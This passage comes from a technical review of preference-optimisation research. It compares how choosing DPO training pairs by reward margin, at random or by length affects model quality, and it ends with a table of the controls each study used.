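Training on random pairs gave nearly all of the improvement. A random 10% came within 1.5 points of the full dataset every time, and beat it on Skywork. Selecting pairs by margin added only 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is less than AlpacaEval's usual standard error, although it raised scores on all four datasets.

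Qi and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained reward models. On Skywork, the selected pairs gave a RewardBench accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 78.1% for the full dataset. Keeping the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0%, so length alone could explain about a quarter of the advantage over random pairs. On the reasoning questions, accuracy was 61.4% for the selected pairs, 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for the full dataset, so most of the loss came from having fewer pairs rather than from the selection rule.

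The method saves some computation. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the full dataset.

### Choosing both responses from a large sample

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) vary the margin without changing the prompts or the number of pairs. For each prompt, a model writes 200 responses and a reward model scores them. They then pick seven responses: the lowest-scoring one, the highest-scoring one, and those closest to μ − 2s, μ − s, μ, μ + s and μ + 2s, where μ is the mean of the prompt's 200 scores and s is their standard deviation. They build one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and train four models on each dataset.

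In most cases, the best dataset paired μ + 2s with μ − 2s. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on this dataset reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than when the highest score was paired with the lowest. Pairing μ + 2s with μ + s gave only 34.6%.

The datasets behind the 48.2% and 34.6% results have the same chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones, so better chosen responses can't explain the 13.6-point gain. Pan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they changed only the rejected responses, but even their narrowest gaps between chosen and rejected responses may already have been wide enough.

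The result for the widest gap is harder to interpret. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues suggest is due to overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may also be so bad that the model learns little from avoiding it.

The exact position of the rejected response may not matter much. When fewer samples are available, the paper recommends using the lowest-scoring of five random responses in place of μ − 2s, and this still worked well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

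Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for image generation in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*. They generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model. DPO learned fastest and reached the best result when trained on the pairs with the largest margins, and improved slowly when trained on those with the smallest. But the largest margin among four images is between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so these pairs also had the highest-scoring chosen images.

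### How far definitions explain the conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate external from implicit margins. *Less is More* found almost no correlation between the two on four datasets, and Gao and colleagues found that external margins overlapped heavily between easy and hard pairs. A subset with small implicit margins can therefore contain many pairs with large external ones, and Huang and colleagues look for this combination. So the case for wide external margins in *Finding the Sweet Spot* does not contradict the case for small implicit margins.

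The word "small" is also confusing. *Less is More* separates margins near zero from strongly negative margins and reports very different results for the two groups. Qi and colleagues put both in one ranking, with the negative margins first.

Different definitions of margin do not fully explain the conflicting results, however. *Less is More* and Qi and colleagues both ranked UltraFeedback pairs by signed implicit margin. In *Less is More*, the most negative pairs scored 37.0, far below the 82.9 for random pairs. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the lowest 10% did slightly better than random pairs.

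The model that computes the margin may account for this. In *Less is More*, that model had trained on UltraFeedback labels, so a strongly negative margin meant that a label conflicted with others in the same dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model with a different training history, so its negative margins may reflect its own preferences more than conflicts among the labels. The two studies also trained different models and selected different shares of the data. Computing both kinds of implicit margin for the same pairs, then training the same model on each selection, would test whether the margin model explains the results.

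*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that the value of a pair depends on the model, the training settings and the objective, as well as the pair itself. Gao and colleagues' results for different model sizes support this.

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, random pairs did nearly as well as small-margin pairs, so the results give little reason to prefer small margins. The evidence against very small external margins is stronger, because it includes a comparison in which the chosen responses were identical. The evidence against pairs with strongly negative implicit margins is also fairly strong for chat benchmarks, but the GSM8K results show that dropping these pairs can damage other abilities.

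### A test with exact rewards

With language models, it is hard to tell whether a weight helps because a win is large or because its label is reliable. Some optimisation problems avoid this difficulty because a computer can calculate the exact value of every solution. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) study several such problems in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. In the orienteering problem, a traveller chooses which places to visit, and in what order, to collect the most prizes within a limit on total travel. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit.

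A neural network constructs many solutions to the same problem, and the method compares them in pairs. The label is always correct and the margin is exact. The method, RWPO, gives the better solution in each pair the weight

w = 1 + λ · (difference in value) / (average difference in the batch)

where λ is 0.5 for these two problems. The baseline trains on preferences without weights. The networks trained on orienteering problems with 100 places and knapsack problems with 200 items, and then solved larger problems without further training. The table gives the average value of their solutions.

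| Problem size | Orienteering, unweighted | Orienteering, RWPO | Knapsack, unweighted | Knapsack, RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training size | 33.26 | 33.29 | 57.63 | 57.63 |
| 500 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 108.8 | 126.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.2 | 99.6 | 147.5 | 253.5 |
| 2,000 | 49.0 | 134.6 | 230.2 | 503.2 |

Exact margins made almost no difference to the final result at the training size, but RWPO did far better on larger problems. We would not expect that gap if the weights only helped the network learn the same thing from fewer comparisons. The two methods seem to have learned different strategies that work equally well at the training size. However, on one route-planning problem with random prizes, the two methods performed almost equally well at size 500.

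The comparison doesn't isolate the weights, because RWPO also changes the loss. For each pair, it adds a term with weight 1 that favours the worse solution. Let z be the scaled difference between the network's scores for the two solutions. The loss is then

−w · log σ(z) − log σ(−z)

and it is lowest at z = log w. A pair with an average difference in value has w = 1.5, so its best z is 0.41. A pair with three times the average difference has w = 2.5 and a best z of 0.92. The unweighted baseline has no such limit and keeps pushing the scores apart. RWPO may therefore generalise better because it limits the separation, because the limit depends on the margin, or both. Its correction for the length of a solution could also matter if the baseline lacked one.

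Zhang and colleagues partly answer this question by also training a version with weights but without the added term. On orienteering problems, its average solution quality was steadier during training than the baseline's but less steady than the full method's. A run with the added term and the same w for every pair would show whether the margins themselves matter.

### Which controls the studies ran

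The table covers each study's main comparisons, and a dash means the study does not describe the control. It leaves out Afzali and colleagues' comparison of CW-PO with filtering because the scores appear to come from different sets of runs.

| Study | Equal updates | Learning rate or β retuned | Random subset or shuffled weights | Chosen quality or length matched | Several seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
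| Tsai and colleagues, margin sweep | – | – | – | Similar chosen scores | – |
| *Less is More* | Between subsets only | – | Random subset | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | – | Learning rate, for plain DPO only | – | – | Three |
| Qi and colleagues | Between subsets only | – | Random subset | Separate test of the longest pairs | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | – | Not needed, as every dataset has the same prompts | Same chosen responses in some comparisons | – |
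| Zhang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – |
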